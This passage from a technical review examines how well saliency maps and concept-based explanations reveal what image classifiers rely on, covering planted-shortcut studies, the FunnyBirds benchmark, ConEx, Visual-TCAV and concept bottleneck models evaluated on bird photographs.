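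Automatic concept-based explanation (ACE) avoids the need for a list by proposing the concepts itself. It cuts images into segments, groups similar segments and runs TCAV on the groups. When Adebayo and colleagues tested the segmentation step on their signals, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur. They also tested a third kind of explanation, which ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. It could expose the tag, but only if the user chose a tagged image to explain and then noticed that the top-ranked training images had tags too.

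### Two hundred people judge a faulty network

The team then gave explanations to 200 people and asked how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group about possible planted signals and told the other group nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, in the control condition, only the network's predictions. The median ratings were:

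| Explanation | Not told, normal network | Not told, spurious network | Told, normal network | Told, spurious network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

None of the explanations led uninformed participants to reject the spurious network. Among informed participants, only TCAV users rejected it, giving it a median rating of 2, compared with 4 in the control group. Informed SmoothGrad users rated it 3, which was not significantly different from the control group's rating. This matches the result for readers of saliency maps in the caption experiment.

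The results in the table are slightly more favorable to the explanations than the paper's summary is. Uninformed participants also rated the spurious network one point lower when given any explanation, a statistically significant difference from the control. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the normal network's rating stayed at 4, so general suspicion does not fully explain the drop. But a rating of 3 would not stop anyone from using the network. About half of the participants had little or no familiarity with machine learning, and all participants judged dog photographs, so the study does not show how a radiologist would do with the hand X-rays.

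Some of the difficulty may lie in how people interpret explanations. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 participants a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. It explained each decision with five other images that it supposedly treated as similar. If all five had the same background as the original, the natural conclusion was that the AI was using the background, which was irrelevant to the danger. Participants rated it 55.0 out of 100 in that case and 53.6 when the backgrounds varied, a difference that was not significant. Only 5 participants clearly preferred varied backgrounds and 14 clearly preferred identical ones, although all had watched a video warning that too much similarity casts doubt on whether an AI will cope with new images. A shortcut can therefore be visible in an explanation without lowering people's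 opinion of the network.

### The reply: train a classifier on the explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argued that explanations contain far more information about unknown signals than Adebayo and colleagues had found. They objected first to the earlier study's measures. Structural similarity applies to maps but not to concept scores, so it cannot show which kind of explanation did better. The measures also have no fixed value for a worthless explanation. To show this, Cardozo and colleagues compared made-up ideal heatmaps, which marked a planted stripe exactly when they should, with heatmaps of pure noise. On the known-signal measure, the ideal maps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. On the other two measures, the scores were within 0.006 of each other.

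This seems to contradict Adebayo and colleagues, who found that random images have a similarity close to zero. The scale of the maps may explain the discrepancy. Structural similarity adds small constants to its numerator and denominator. For two unrelated maps with the same average and the same variance $s^2$, it reduces to $C/(2s^2 + C)$, where $C$ is commonly 0.0009 for values between 0 and 1. With a variance of 0.1 the result is about 0.004, but with a variance of 0.00001 it is about 0.98. Two faint, unrelated maps can therefore score as nearly identical.

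Cardozo and colleagues replaced the similarity score with a prediction task. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious networks and 100 clean ones. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to predict, from a single explanation, whether the network was spurious or clean. They tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, and an uninformative explanation scores 0.5.

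The idea comes from information theory. A perfect classifier's loss, in bits, would be

$$\ell = 1 - D_{JS},$$

where $D_{JS}$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 if spurious and clean networks produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if their explanations never overlap. Real classifiers were rarely good enough for the equation to hold, so the researchers used accuracy instead. It separated the invented maps as it should, giving 0.823 to the ideal ones and 0.512 to the noise.

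They then tested real methods on two sets of simple computer-generated shapes, with a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image as the planted signal. Heatmaps from Integrated Gradients scored 0.72 to 0.83 on flat shapes and 0.99 to 1.00 on three-dimensional scenes. A concept method that predicts concept labels from the network's activations scored 0.57 to 0.74 across both sets, lower than the heatmaps in five of the six comparisons. On the three-dimensional scenes, the heatmaps revealed a spurious network at least 98% of the time, even for images from unaffected classes without the signal. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that would alert a person.

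This reverses the ranking from the earlier study, but the two studies measured different things. The concept method was not TCAV, and it condenses each image into a few labels, while a heatmap has a value for every pixel. More importantly, the classifier was trained on explanations from 70 networks with exactly the signal it would be tested on. The engineer has one network and no labelled collection of corrupted ones, and she would need to know the signal already to build one. The high accuracies show that heatmaps contain traces of the reliance, but not that someone could use them to find an unknown tag. Cardozo and colleagues call for new techniques to extract this information.

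### Searching without a name for the signal

Later researchers have tried extraction methods that an engineer with a single network could use. One is to look at many saliency maps together. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) notes that individual maps can look reasonable because many images don't contain the signal. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) automatically groups similar maps, so a cluster focused on a watermark might stand out. In the study's experiments, SpRAy struggled with complex features and with signals whose counterexamples were very rare.

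Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, add that clustering depends too much on position, since a watermark that moves between corners could end up in several clusters. They used a segmentation model to outline named parts, such as "mane" or "eyes", and averaged the saliency within each part. They trained networks to separate horses from zebras, with a watermark in a random corner of some zebra pictures. The watermark ranked clearly among the most influential parts once it appeared in about 15% of the zebra training pictures, while test accuracy barely depended on it until that share passed 25%. Every network was scored on the same watermarked pictures, so the watermark's visibility alone cannot explain why its rank rose with the training share. This control helps with the false-alarm problem, but the researchers had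 put "watermark" on the list of parts themselves.

A long list of candidate concepts may happen to include the shortcut a model relies on. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a model that sorted chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. One of its top-ranked concepts was "wiring", and the X-rays that activated it most showed pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. Like a hospital tag, these are signs that a doctor already thought the patient was ill.

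Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test of the original question in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*. They did not give their method the signal's name or any labels for it. They cut the images that a network assigned to a class into patches, recorded each patch's activations, and factorised the activations into sums of a few directions, ten in their main experiments. Each direction serves as an unnamed concept.

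To find the suspicious ones, they looked at the network's mistakes. Their Waterbirds images show birds pasted onto backgrounds, and in training 95% of the waterbirds had water behind them. A waterbird on land that the network misses still has its beak and feathers, and mostly lacks the water. If one nudges the activations towards the correct answer, the water concept should therefore switch on. For a landbird on water that the network calls a waterbird, the same nudge should switch the water concept off. The score for a concept is

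$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(E_{FN} + E_{FP}),$$

where $E_{FN}$ is the net share of missed images in which the nudge switches the concept on, and $E_{FP}$ is the net share of wrongly included images in which it switches the concept off. With shares of 0.6 and 0.7, the score would be 0.65.

On Waterbirds, concepts that scored above 0.55 were reliably about the background, which filled more than 80% of their most typical patches on average. Vitry and colleagues tested reliance directly by removing these concepts from the activations. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 45.9% to 63.8%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen concepts left it at 43.7%. So an explanation method found a planted signal without anyone specifying it in advance, at least when the signal was a background.

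It did less well on photographs of celebrities, where the network had to recognise blond hair and the planted correlation was with gender. The suspicious concepts had an average correlation with gender of only 0.16, against 0.12 for the other concepts, and mostly showed the length and shape of hair. Removing them still raised the worst group's accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%. Vitry and colleagues suspect that gender is spread over too much of the face for a method based on small patches, a limitation that would probably also apply to a background blur. False alarms are also possible, because the working threshold was 0.55 and the reported upper limit for concepts in the unbiased networks, on coloured digits, was 0.7.

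The method also needs labelled images that the network gets wrong. Adebayo and colleagues' engineer might not have any with errors caused by the tag. If every pre-pubertal hand in her test set had the tag and no other hand did, relying on the tag would cause few mistakes, so the method would have almost nothing to search.

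## Synthetic birds with removable parts: maps that locate concepts

A planted tag tests whether an explanation can find one cue. Most classifiers weigh several cues at once, so a good explanation should also rank them correctly. Checking the ranking requires removing each part of an object and measuring the change in the class score. This is hard with photographs because blanking out a region creates an unusual input. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, avoided this problem by rendering synthetic birds with removable parts.

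Their dataset shows cartoon birds of 50 invented species. Every bird has the same neutral body and five added parts: beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The researchers designed 4 beaks, 6 wings, 4 feet, 3 eyes and 9 tails, and randomly chose 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations as the species. They rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects. A human expert classified 97.4% of the test images correctly.

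In half of the training images, they removed a random number of parts, from none to all five. The network has therefore seen birds without tails during training. If the remaining parts fit several species, the training label gives each of those species equal probability. After training, a tester can render the same bird from the same angle without its beak and attribute the change in the class score to the beak.

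### Scoring an explanation by parts

To compare different kinds of explanation, Hesse and colleagues convert each one into an importance score for each part and a list of important parts. For a saliency map, a part's score is the sum of the map's values inside the part's outline, and the part counts as important if its score exceeds a set share of the map's total.

Correctness uses the importance scores. The tester removes each part in turn, records how far the score for the bird's species falls, and computes the Spearman rank correlation $\rho$ between these drops and the explanation's scores. The average over $N$ test images, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is

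$$SD = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho_n .$$

Suppose removing the tail, beak, wings, feet and eyes lowers the score by 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.5, and a saliency map gives the same parts 30, 20, 40, 8 and 2. The map wrongly ranks the wings first, so $\rho$ is 0.7 and the correctness for this image is 0.85. Random maps would have an average correctness of 0.5.

Completeness is scored from the list of important parts. Half of the score averages three checks: whether the listed parts are enough to identify the species, whether the prediction stays the same when only those parts remain, and whether it changes when they are removed. A map that marked the whole bird would pass all three, so the other half penalises a map for marking parts or background objects whose removal lowers the class score by less than 5%.

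Contrastivity tests whether the explanation changes with the class. The tester picks two other species, each sharing a different pair of parts with the bird, for example one with the same beak and tail and one with the same wings and feet. The map for the first species should put more weight on the beak and tail, and less on the wings and feet, than the map for the second. Guessing gives 0.5 here too.

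### How the methods ranked

Hesse and colleagues scored 24 combinations of a network and an explanation method. The table gives a selection.

| Method | Network | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Relevance propagation for transformers | ViT-B/16 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Grad-CAM | VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
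| B-cos | modified ResNet-50 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| RISE | ViT-B/16 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Attention rollout | ViT-B/16 | 0.81 | 0.76 | n/a | n/a |
| ProtoPNet, as first published | ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

BagNet, one of the models with a built-in explanation, ranked first. It classifies small pieces of the image separately with a linear rule, so its heatmap stays close to the computation. B-cos networks, which are trained to align their weights with the important parts of the input, also have built-in explanations. They barely beat Integrated Gradients on an ordinary ResNet-50, so a built-in explanation is not guaranteed to be better.

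Correctness was the weakest score for most methods. The 0.59 for Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.18, so the map found most of the parts that mattered but gave little information about their relative importance. Attention rollout did better, with a correlation of about 0.52, so the combined attention weights in this vision transformer carried some information about which parts the model relied on. But rollout gives the same map for every class, so it has no contrastivity score, and the benchmark enters a zero.

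The last row of the table, for ProtoPNet, is wrong. This model classifies a bird by comparing patches of the image with prototype patches from the training images. Hesse and colleagues concluded from its correctness score of 0.24 that its explanations were poor. In *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024) found an error in the benchmark's code for ProtoPNet. Fixing it raised correctness to 0.75. The benchmark had also represented each matching patch by a rectangle, which could cover nearly the whole bird even when only one part matched. Using the model's own similarity maps instead raised correctness to 0.83, higher than any score in the original study, though contrastivity reached only 0.64. *SIC* (2025) still reports 0.24 for ProtoPNet, beside 0.72 for its own model.

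Even with the correction, many of ProtoPNet's matches do not pair like with like. Hesse and colleagues checked 1,000 of them and found that only 510 paired a patch with a prototype showing the same part, such as a beak with a beak. A heatmap built from ProtoPNet's matches can rank the parts well even when the stated reason, "this looks like that", makes no sense to a person.

### Visual-TCAV: from a concept to a place

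The benchmark needs a number for each region of an image. TCAV doesn't provide these numbers, but Visual-TCAV, the rival score that De Santis and colleagues tested on their tagged images of taxis and zebras, provides them.

It computes the CAV without training a probe, as the average activations for the concept pictures minus the average activations for random pictures. It then averages the CAV over all positions in the grid, which leaves one weight $p_k$ for each activation grid $A^k$. The concept map is

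$$M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k p_k A^k\Big).$$

This is Grad-CAM's formula with weights taken from the concept instead of the gradient. The map shows where the network detects the concept and is the same for every class. Visual-TCAV rescales it so that 0 matches the typical response to random pictures and 1 matches the typical strong response to the concept pictures.

Visual-TCAV measures separately how much the concept matters to a class. Integrated Gradients, applied to the layer's activations instead of the pixels, gives each activation a share of the class score. Visual-TCAV then adds up the shares that belong to the concept's grids in the places where the concept map is active. Suppose a layer has two grids with concept weights of 0.8 and −0.4, and in one cell the activations are 5 and 1. The raw map value is 0.8 × 5 − 0.4 × 1 = 3.6, or 0.9 if 4 counts as a full response. If the two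 activations' shares of the class score are 0.30 and 0.10, only the first counts, because the second grid has a negative weight. The cell contributes its map value times that share, 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27.

In the experiment with tags, these attributions followed the networks' behaviour more closely than TCAV's scores did. The attribution for the zebra itself rose and fell with accuracy on wrongly tagged zebras, and the attribution for the "C" tag moved the opposite way. The "Z" tag correctly got almost no attribution in the network trained only on tagged pictures, which identified zebras by the absence of the other two tags. But the method can't show that rule, because it discards negative attributions in networks with more than two classes.

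### ConEx: adding up the concepts

Visual-TCAV explains one concept at a time, and the user must think of the concept and collect pictures of it. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, automated both steps and combined the concepts into one saliency map. The method works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, lists visual attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears" for a golden retriever.
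2. GroundedSAM, a segmentation model that outlines whatever a phrase describes, looks for each attribute in the class's images. ConEx keeps an attribute if it appears in at least 15% of the images and meets a 20% threshold for overlap with the object's outline. This left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet.
3. For each concept, ConEx takes 100 outlined regions that show it and 100 that show other concepts. It runs each region through the network with the surroundings masked out. The CAV is the difference between the two average activations.
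4. Averaging the CAV over positions gives one weight per activation grid, $v_{k,h}$ for concept $k$ and grid $h$. As in Visual-TCAV, the weighted sum of the grids gives a concept map $M_k$ with values from 0 to 1.
5. ConEx multiplies the concept map by a relevance map for the class, which it obtains by layer-wise relevance propagation: $C_k = M_k \cdot \sum_h \mathrm{ReLU}(v_{k,h})\, S_h$, where $S_h$ is the relevance of grid $h$.
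6. It blanks out the region where the concept map is above its mean and measures the relative fall in the class probability, $w_k = (p - p_{\setminus k})/p$.
7. The final map is the weighted sum $\sum_k w_k C_k$.

Suppose a network gives a hornbill a probability of 0.80. Blanking the beak region lowers it to 0.20, and blanking the tail region lowers it to 0.72, so the beak gets a weight of 0.75 and the tail 0.10. If both regions have the same concept and relevance values, the masking test alone makes the beak 7.5 times as bright as the tail in the final map.

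### ConEx's scores and their baselines

Elisha and colleagues ran ConEx on the FunnyBirds benchmark's ResNet-50 and compared it with five saliency methods. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM are variants of Grad-CAM, and Iterated Integrated Attributions is related to Integrated Gradients. The last row comes from the original benchmark.

| Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|
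| RISE | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Score-CAM | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Iterated Integrated Attributions | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| ConEx | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients (Hesse and colleagues) | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 |

ConEx beat all five baselines on every score, but the baselines did not include plain Integrated Gradients. Published results for Integrated Gradients on the same type of network are better than ConEx's on completeness and contrastivity and worse on correctness. The comparison across papers is rough, since Grad-CAM's contrastivity was 0.78 in the original benchmark and 0.68 in the ConEx evaluation, but it still gives reason to doubt that ConEx is the best method on this benchmark. BagNet, a different network, scores higher than ConEx on all three.

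The other tests used photographs. One was pixel deletion, scored by the area under the curve of the class probability, so a low value is good. The insertion test adds the pixels back in the same order, and a high value is good. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the scores were:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 59.11 | 8.49 |
| Iterated Integrated Attributions | 58.03 | 9.53 |
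| Grad-CAM | 54.81 | 12.74 |
| RISE | 53.96 | 13.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 49.12 | 11.54 |

ConEx also came first with the two other convolutional networks and on two more datasets, one of real birds and one of dogs. Its lead over Iterated Integrated Attributions was small, at 0.5 to 1.3 points on insertion and 0.4 to 1.4 on deletion.

### How much of this is due to the concepts?

These results don't show that concepts predict reliance better than saliency maps do, because ConEx contains a saliency map. It also contains a masking test, so some of its advantage is expected on the correctness, insertion and deletion scores, which all come from removing or hiding parts of the image. The overlap is especially close on FunnyBirds, where Elisha and colleagues gave ConEx the beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail as its concepts. ConEx therefore blanked roughly the regions that the benchmark removes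 and measured nearly the same quantity.

With that much help, a correctness of 0.64, equivalent to a rank correlation of 0.28, is surprisingly low. There are several possible reasons. The concept maps come from a coarse grid, so the masked region may miss a small part or include its neighbour. The network had seen birds without beaks in training, but not birds with a black patch over the beak. The final map multiplies the masking weight by two other quantities, which can change the order.

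Masking alone doesn't guarantee a good score either. RISE builds its map only by hiding random regions and observing the output, and it did poorly in both tables, so ConEx must benefit from choosing better regions. In its ablations, replacing ConEx's CAVs with those of four other concept methods lowered the insertion score from 59.21 to between 56.98 and 58.16. Replacing the relevance map with a SHAP map gave 56.99, against 47.54 for SHAP alone. Most of SHAP's gain therefore seems to come from the shared procedure rather than from ConEx's particular concept directions. The ablations don't include the most informative control, a version that keeps the segments and masking weights but has no CAVs.

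ConEx's concept list can also hide a network's shortcuts, because ConEx discards attributes that overlap too little with the object. If a classifier recognised huskies by the snow around them, "snow" would probably fail the filter, and the final map would have no concept to represent it. The same applies to a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray. Elisha and colleagues suggest that grounding explanations in human-aligned concepts may reduce the influence of spurious correlations. Reducing it only in the explanation is a drawback, since the network would still rely on the snow. FunnyBirds can't reveal this failure because the ResNet-50 in the benchmark almost completely ignored the background objects.

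### Transformers

ConEx's location maps work only for convolutional networks, where a cell in the activation grid mostly reflects the part of the image beneath it. For vision transformers, ConEx gives only scores for whole classes. Attention in these networks mixes information from the whole image into every patch token, and a patch of 16 × 16 pixels may cut a small part such as a beak in two. Elisha and colleagues call localised concept explanation for transformers "an open challenge".

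*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) reports that some concepts in the vision transformer DINO activate away from the object that triggers them and stop activating when the object is removed. A map of where such a concept is active would point to the wrong place. Saliency methods do better here, since relevance propagation for transformers had one of the highest mean scores on FunnyBirds.

### From cartoon birds to photographs

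The invented species are defined by five parts, so a list of five concepts covers everything that distinguishes them. No such list exists for photographs of huskies. The rendered parts also vary independently across the 2,592 possible combinations. In nature, a hooked beak tends to come with talons, so a network can use either cue, and an explanation must identify which one it used.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, applied part of the test to ImageNet. They divided each photograph into 16 patches, deleted one patch at a time and correlated the drops in the class score with the map's totals for the patches. They first trained each network a little further on images with one random patch missing, so that blank patches would be familiar. When they deleted the most damaging patch from each image, the original ResNet-50 classified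 41.9% of the images correctly and the retrained one 54.0%, although their accuracy on intact images was nearly the same.

The best general-purpose saliency method reached a correlation of 0.25 on the ResNet-50, and BagNet reached 0.797. Results on photographs were therefore broadly like those on the birds, with weak rankings from standard methods and much better ones from BagNet. BagNet classified the birds perfectly, so its lower accuracy showed only on ImageNet, where it was right 68.4% of the time, against 76.9% for the ResNet-50.

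One patch may hold half a beak and some sky, however, so this test can't check a claim about beaks. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) tested concepts on photographs by adding and removing them. Their method takes names from a language model, uses the image-and-text model CLIP to locate each name in the image, and then fits directions in the network's activations to those locations. Adding the top concepts restored the prediction better than with FACE, whose concepts have no names (0.973 against 0.952 on ImageNet). But removing FACE's concepts damaged the prediction more (0.939 against 0.902). FACE fits its concepts to the classifier's output without requiring that a person could name them, so the network may rely on some things that aren't on any list of words.

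Image generators may eventually make it possible to remove parts from photographs. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) describes a prompt for removing a named concept from a picture while keeping everything else as similar as possible. In its example, the generator removes the grass, the plastic or the roundness from a picture of a golf ball. Removing the grass is like removing a cartoon bird's tail, but removing the roundness unavoidably changes the ball's outline and shading too, so a fall in the class score would have several possible causes.

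## Bird photographs: do concept predictions come from the right body part?

Researchers can check whether a concept's evidence comes from the body part in its name, even in photographs, where they can't simply remove the part. They usually use CUB-200-2011, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Annotators marked the positions of 15 body parts in each photograph and recorded which of 312 attributes, such as "grey leg" or "striped wing", the bird had. A concept bottleneck model predicts these attributes and then predicts the species from them alone. If it computes the "grey leg" score from the bird's head, its explanation is misleading even when the legs are grey. A person who inspects the legs and corrects the score would also be changing a number that the rest of the model uses as evidence about the head.

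### Drawing a map for one concept

Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, examined bottleneck models built on an already trained network. They took a ResNet-18 that classified the 200 species and fitted a concept activation vector for each of 112 concepts, using 100 photographs with the concept and 100 without it. A single linear layer then predicted the species from the 112 concept scores. This model classified 59.1% of the test photographs correctly, and the original network classified 75.4% correctly.

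The model computes a concept score by averaging each of the network's last activation grids over its cells, then taking a weighted sum of the averages, using the vector's weights. Aysel and colleagues made a concept map by skipping the averaging and taking the weighted sum of the grids themselves, as in Visual-TCAV but with negative values kept. The map's average over its cells equals the concept score up to a constant factor, so the map shows exactly what share of the score each cell contributes. If a map's four cells have the values 6, 1, 1 and 0, and the first lies over the head, that cell contributes three quarters of the score.

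Their localisation measure resizes the map to the size of the photograph, keeps the fraction α/12 of pixels with the highest values, and counts a hit if the marked centre of the right body part is among them. With α = 1 the region is a twelfth of the image, roughly the area of one of the 12 body parts in the test. With α = 3 it is a quarter, and with α = 6 it is half. The test covered only the 89 concepts that belong to a particular part, so it excluded concepts such as overall size.

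The table shows the percentage of photographs in which the most important concept scored a hit. Aysel and colleagues ranked importance in three ways: by the concept's weight for the species, by its score in the photograph, and by the product of the two. The last column shows the percentage of hits expected from a randomly placed region of the same size.

| Region kept | Ranked by weight | Ranked by score | Ranked by product | Random region |
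|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 (strict) | 10.8 | 14.9 | 13.3 | 8.3 |
| α = 3 (loose) | 29.6 | 39.2 | 33.4 | 25.0 |
| α = 6 (half the image) | 52.3 | 54.5 | 59.0 | 50.0 |

Most of these results are only slightly better than chance. Even that small margin may not reflect any ability to find parts, because every marked position lies on the bird, so a map that highlighted the whole bird would beat a random region. In one example, the map for "grey leg" on a white-breasted nuthatch covers the bird's whole body. In another photograph, the map for "blue crown" highlights the area around the leg.

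### Is the map at fault?

A low score could mean that the model predicts the concept from the wrong place, or that the map is wrong. Aysel and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether their maps capture the true location of a concept. The same doubt applies to Grad-CAM, which many studies use to locate the concepts of bottleneck models. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025), in *Show and Tell*, warn that gradient-based maps are highly sensitive to noise in the gradient. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SL-CBM*, found that Grad-CAM maps for transformer-based bottleneck models often highlighted the entire image, even when the predictions were correct.

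For many bottleneck models on convolutional networks, the main problem with concept maps is stretching them over the photograph, not gradient noise. When a concept score is a weighted sum of averaged grids, its gradient with respect to each activation is a fixed weight, so Grad-CAM gives the same map as the method of Aysel and colleagues, apart from a constant factor and the removal of negative values. But a cell in the last layer of a ResNet-18 draws on most or all of the image, so a cell over the head can carry information about the leg. The map can therefore show each cell's contribution to the score correctly and still highlight the wrong body part.

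Removing the body part from the image avoids this difficulty. *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a standard bottleneck model assigned "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4%. Grad-CAM placed the evidence on the bird's underside, and removing the head lowered the probability only to 82.7%. In this case, the map correctly indicated that the forehead mattered little.

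Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, ran a similar test on 300 CUB photographs, blacking out a box around the relevant part. Two existing bottleneck models kept on average 87% and 90% of their concept scores. But a black box over a beak might itself count as evidence for "black beak". A network that used both the head and the leg could also keep a high "grey leg" score after losing one of them, so a high remaining score shows that the part was not necessary, but not that the network ignored it.

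Huang and colleagues also ran a larger comparison using maps from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. They placed a 90 × 90-pixel box around each map's highest point and checked whether it contained the marked part. Standard bottleneck models scored 18.9% to 26.2% on five convolutional networks and 11.7% to 13.7% on three transformers. Given what Zhang and colleagues saw, the maps may account for part of the transformers' lower scores.

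### A network that uses one small patch per concept

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, avoided the mapping problem by changing the network. They used BagNet-33, in which each final cell depends on a patch of only 33 × 33 pixels. At every cell, the model measures how similar the activations are to a learned vector for the concept, and the highest similarity in the image becomes the concept's score. A single patch therefore determines the score, and its position is known without Grad-CAM or any other approximation. The cells are 8 pixels apart and the first is centred at pixel 16, so a peak in column 10, counting from zero, is centred 16 + 8 × 10 = 96 pixels from the left edge.

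The researchers measured the distance from the centre of the peak patch to the marked part and divided it by 224, the image width in pixels. They then calculated the share of peaks closer than a threshold. They included only cases in which the bird had the concept, the annotator was fairly sure of it, the model predicted it and the part was visible, which left about 68,000 to 77,000 photograph-concept pairs.

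About 95% of the peaks fell within the loose threshold of 0.5. That is a distance of 112 pixels, or half the width of a picture already cropped around the bird, so a peak on the head would often count as a hit for the belly. The result mostly shows that the peaks were on the bird. At the strict threshold of 0.15, about 34 pixels, the share was 42% for a model trained with one set of concept labels per species and 48% for a model trained with labels for each image. The results for separate parts differ much more:

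| Body part | Labels per species | Labels per image |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

For concepts such as "grey leg", the peak was near the leg in only 3% or 4% of cases. A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the picture, so a random patch would do roughly as well. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that legs and tails score badly because they are small and stick out from the body, and because the grid of cells is coarse. Those reasons do not explain the results for the body and the wing, where the score roughly doubled when only the labels changed.

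The team also compared concepts that share a description but belong to different parts, such as "yellow wing" and "yellow belly". The peak was closer to the concept's own part than to the other part in 51.9% of cases with per-species labels and 56.9% with per-image labels, where chance is 50%.

### How the wrong place gives the right label

Most bottleneck models for CUB use simplified annotations that keep only 112 of the 312 attributes. If most photographs of a species have an attribute, every photograph of that species gets the label. A network that recognises the species can then get every concept right without using the parts that the concepts describe. If a gull's bill identifies its species and that species is labelled "grey leg", the bill predicts the label perfectly, even in photographs where the gull is sitting on its legs. In those photographs, training penalises a network that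 depends on seeing the leg.

This helps explain why the head dominates the table, because heads are highly distinctive of bird species. Per-image labels weaken the shortcut but don't remove it, since attributes also occur together in nature.

High concept accuracy can therefore be a warning sign. Saralajew and colleagues found that species-level labels agree with image-level labels on only about 82% of pairs, yet standard bottleneck models reach about 95% accuracy on the species-level labels. They conclude that models can get well above 82% only by predicting attributes typical of the species. But 82% is probably too low a ceiling, because a single crowd worker labelled each image and some of the disagreements must be that worker's mistakes. Keeping only the labels that workers were most certain of raised agreement to just 84%, so workers' uncertainty is not the main cause of the disagreement.

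The concept scores also contained more information about the species than the concepts themselves seem to. Classifiers given the annotators' labels for each image identified the species at most 37.5% of the time. A linear classifier reached 72% with concept scores from a ResNet-50 and 43% with scores from BagNet-33. Much of the difference between the two networks presumably comes from evidence outside the local patch, although they differ in more than patch size.

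A final experiment blurred parts of the bird, a test that works on any network. In the BagNet model trained with labels per species, blurring a head part lowered the scores of its concepts by 0.755 on a scale from −1 to 1, while blurring other parts lowered theirs by only 0.135. The researchers also tested a concept embedding model, a popular variant of the bottleneck that passes a vector for each concept to the species classifier instead of a single number. Blurring the right part lowered its concept scores by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blurring an unrelated part lowered them by 0.031. The predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, so the model did respond to the missing part, but the concept scores that a user would inspect hardly changed.

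### Training concepts to stay in place

Several groups have tried to fix the problem during training. Huang and colleagues blamed the averaging step, which mixes information from across the image before the model predicts any concept. They replaced it with learned prototypes that each respond to the single best-matching cell. They also added training objectives that keep deep activations aligned with the image and push concepts about different parts towards different places. Scores on their 90-pixel box test rose to between 42.4% and 70.5%. The training used no marked positions, and the models identified species at least as accurately as standard bottleneck models. Concept accuracy fell clearly when they blanked out the relevant parts, as it should if the model relies on those parts.

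Jeon and colleagues worked with label-free bottleneck models, for which a language model lists the concepts and CLIP judges which ones are present. Their method gives each concept a prototype and uses CLIP's scores for small crops of the image to tie the prototype to suitable regions. It then trains the network so that each region's influence on a concept score matches its similarity to the concept's prototype. They compared the result with two earlier models on CUB (all values in percent):

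| Model | Part inside highlighted area | Overlap with part's box | Concept score kept after deleting part | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free bottleneck | 65.3 | 28.3 | 87.2 | 73.2 |
| VLG-CBM | 53.8 | 22.7 | 90.4 | 76.5 |
| Locality-aware bottleneck | 72.4 | 29.7 | 79.3 | 75.2 |

VLG-CBM uses an object detector only to decide which concepts are present in the training images, and nothing forces the network to use the detected regions.

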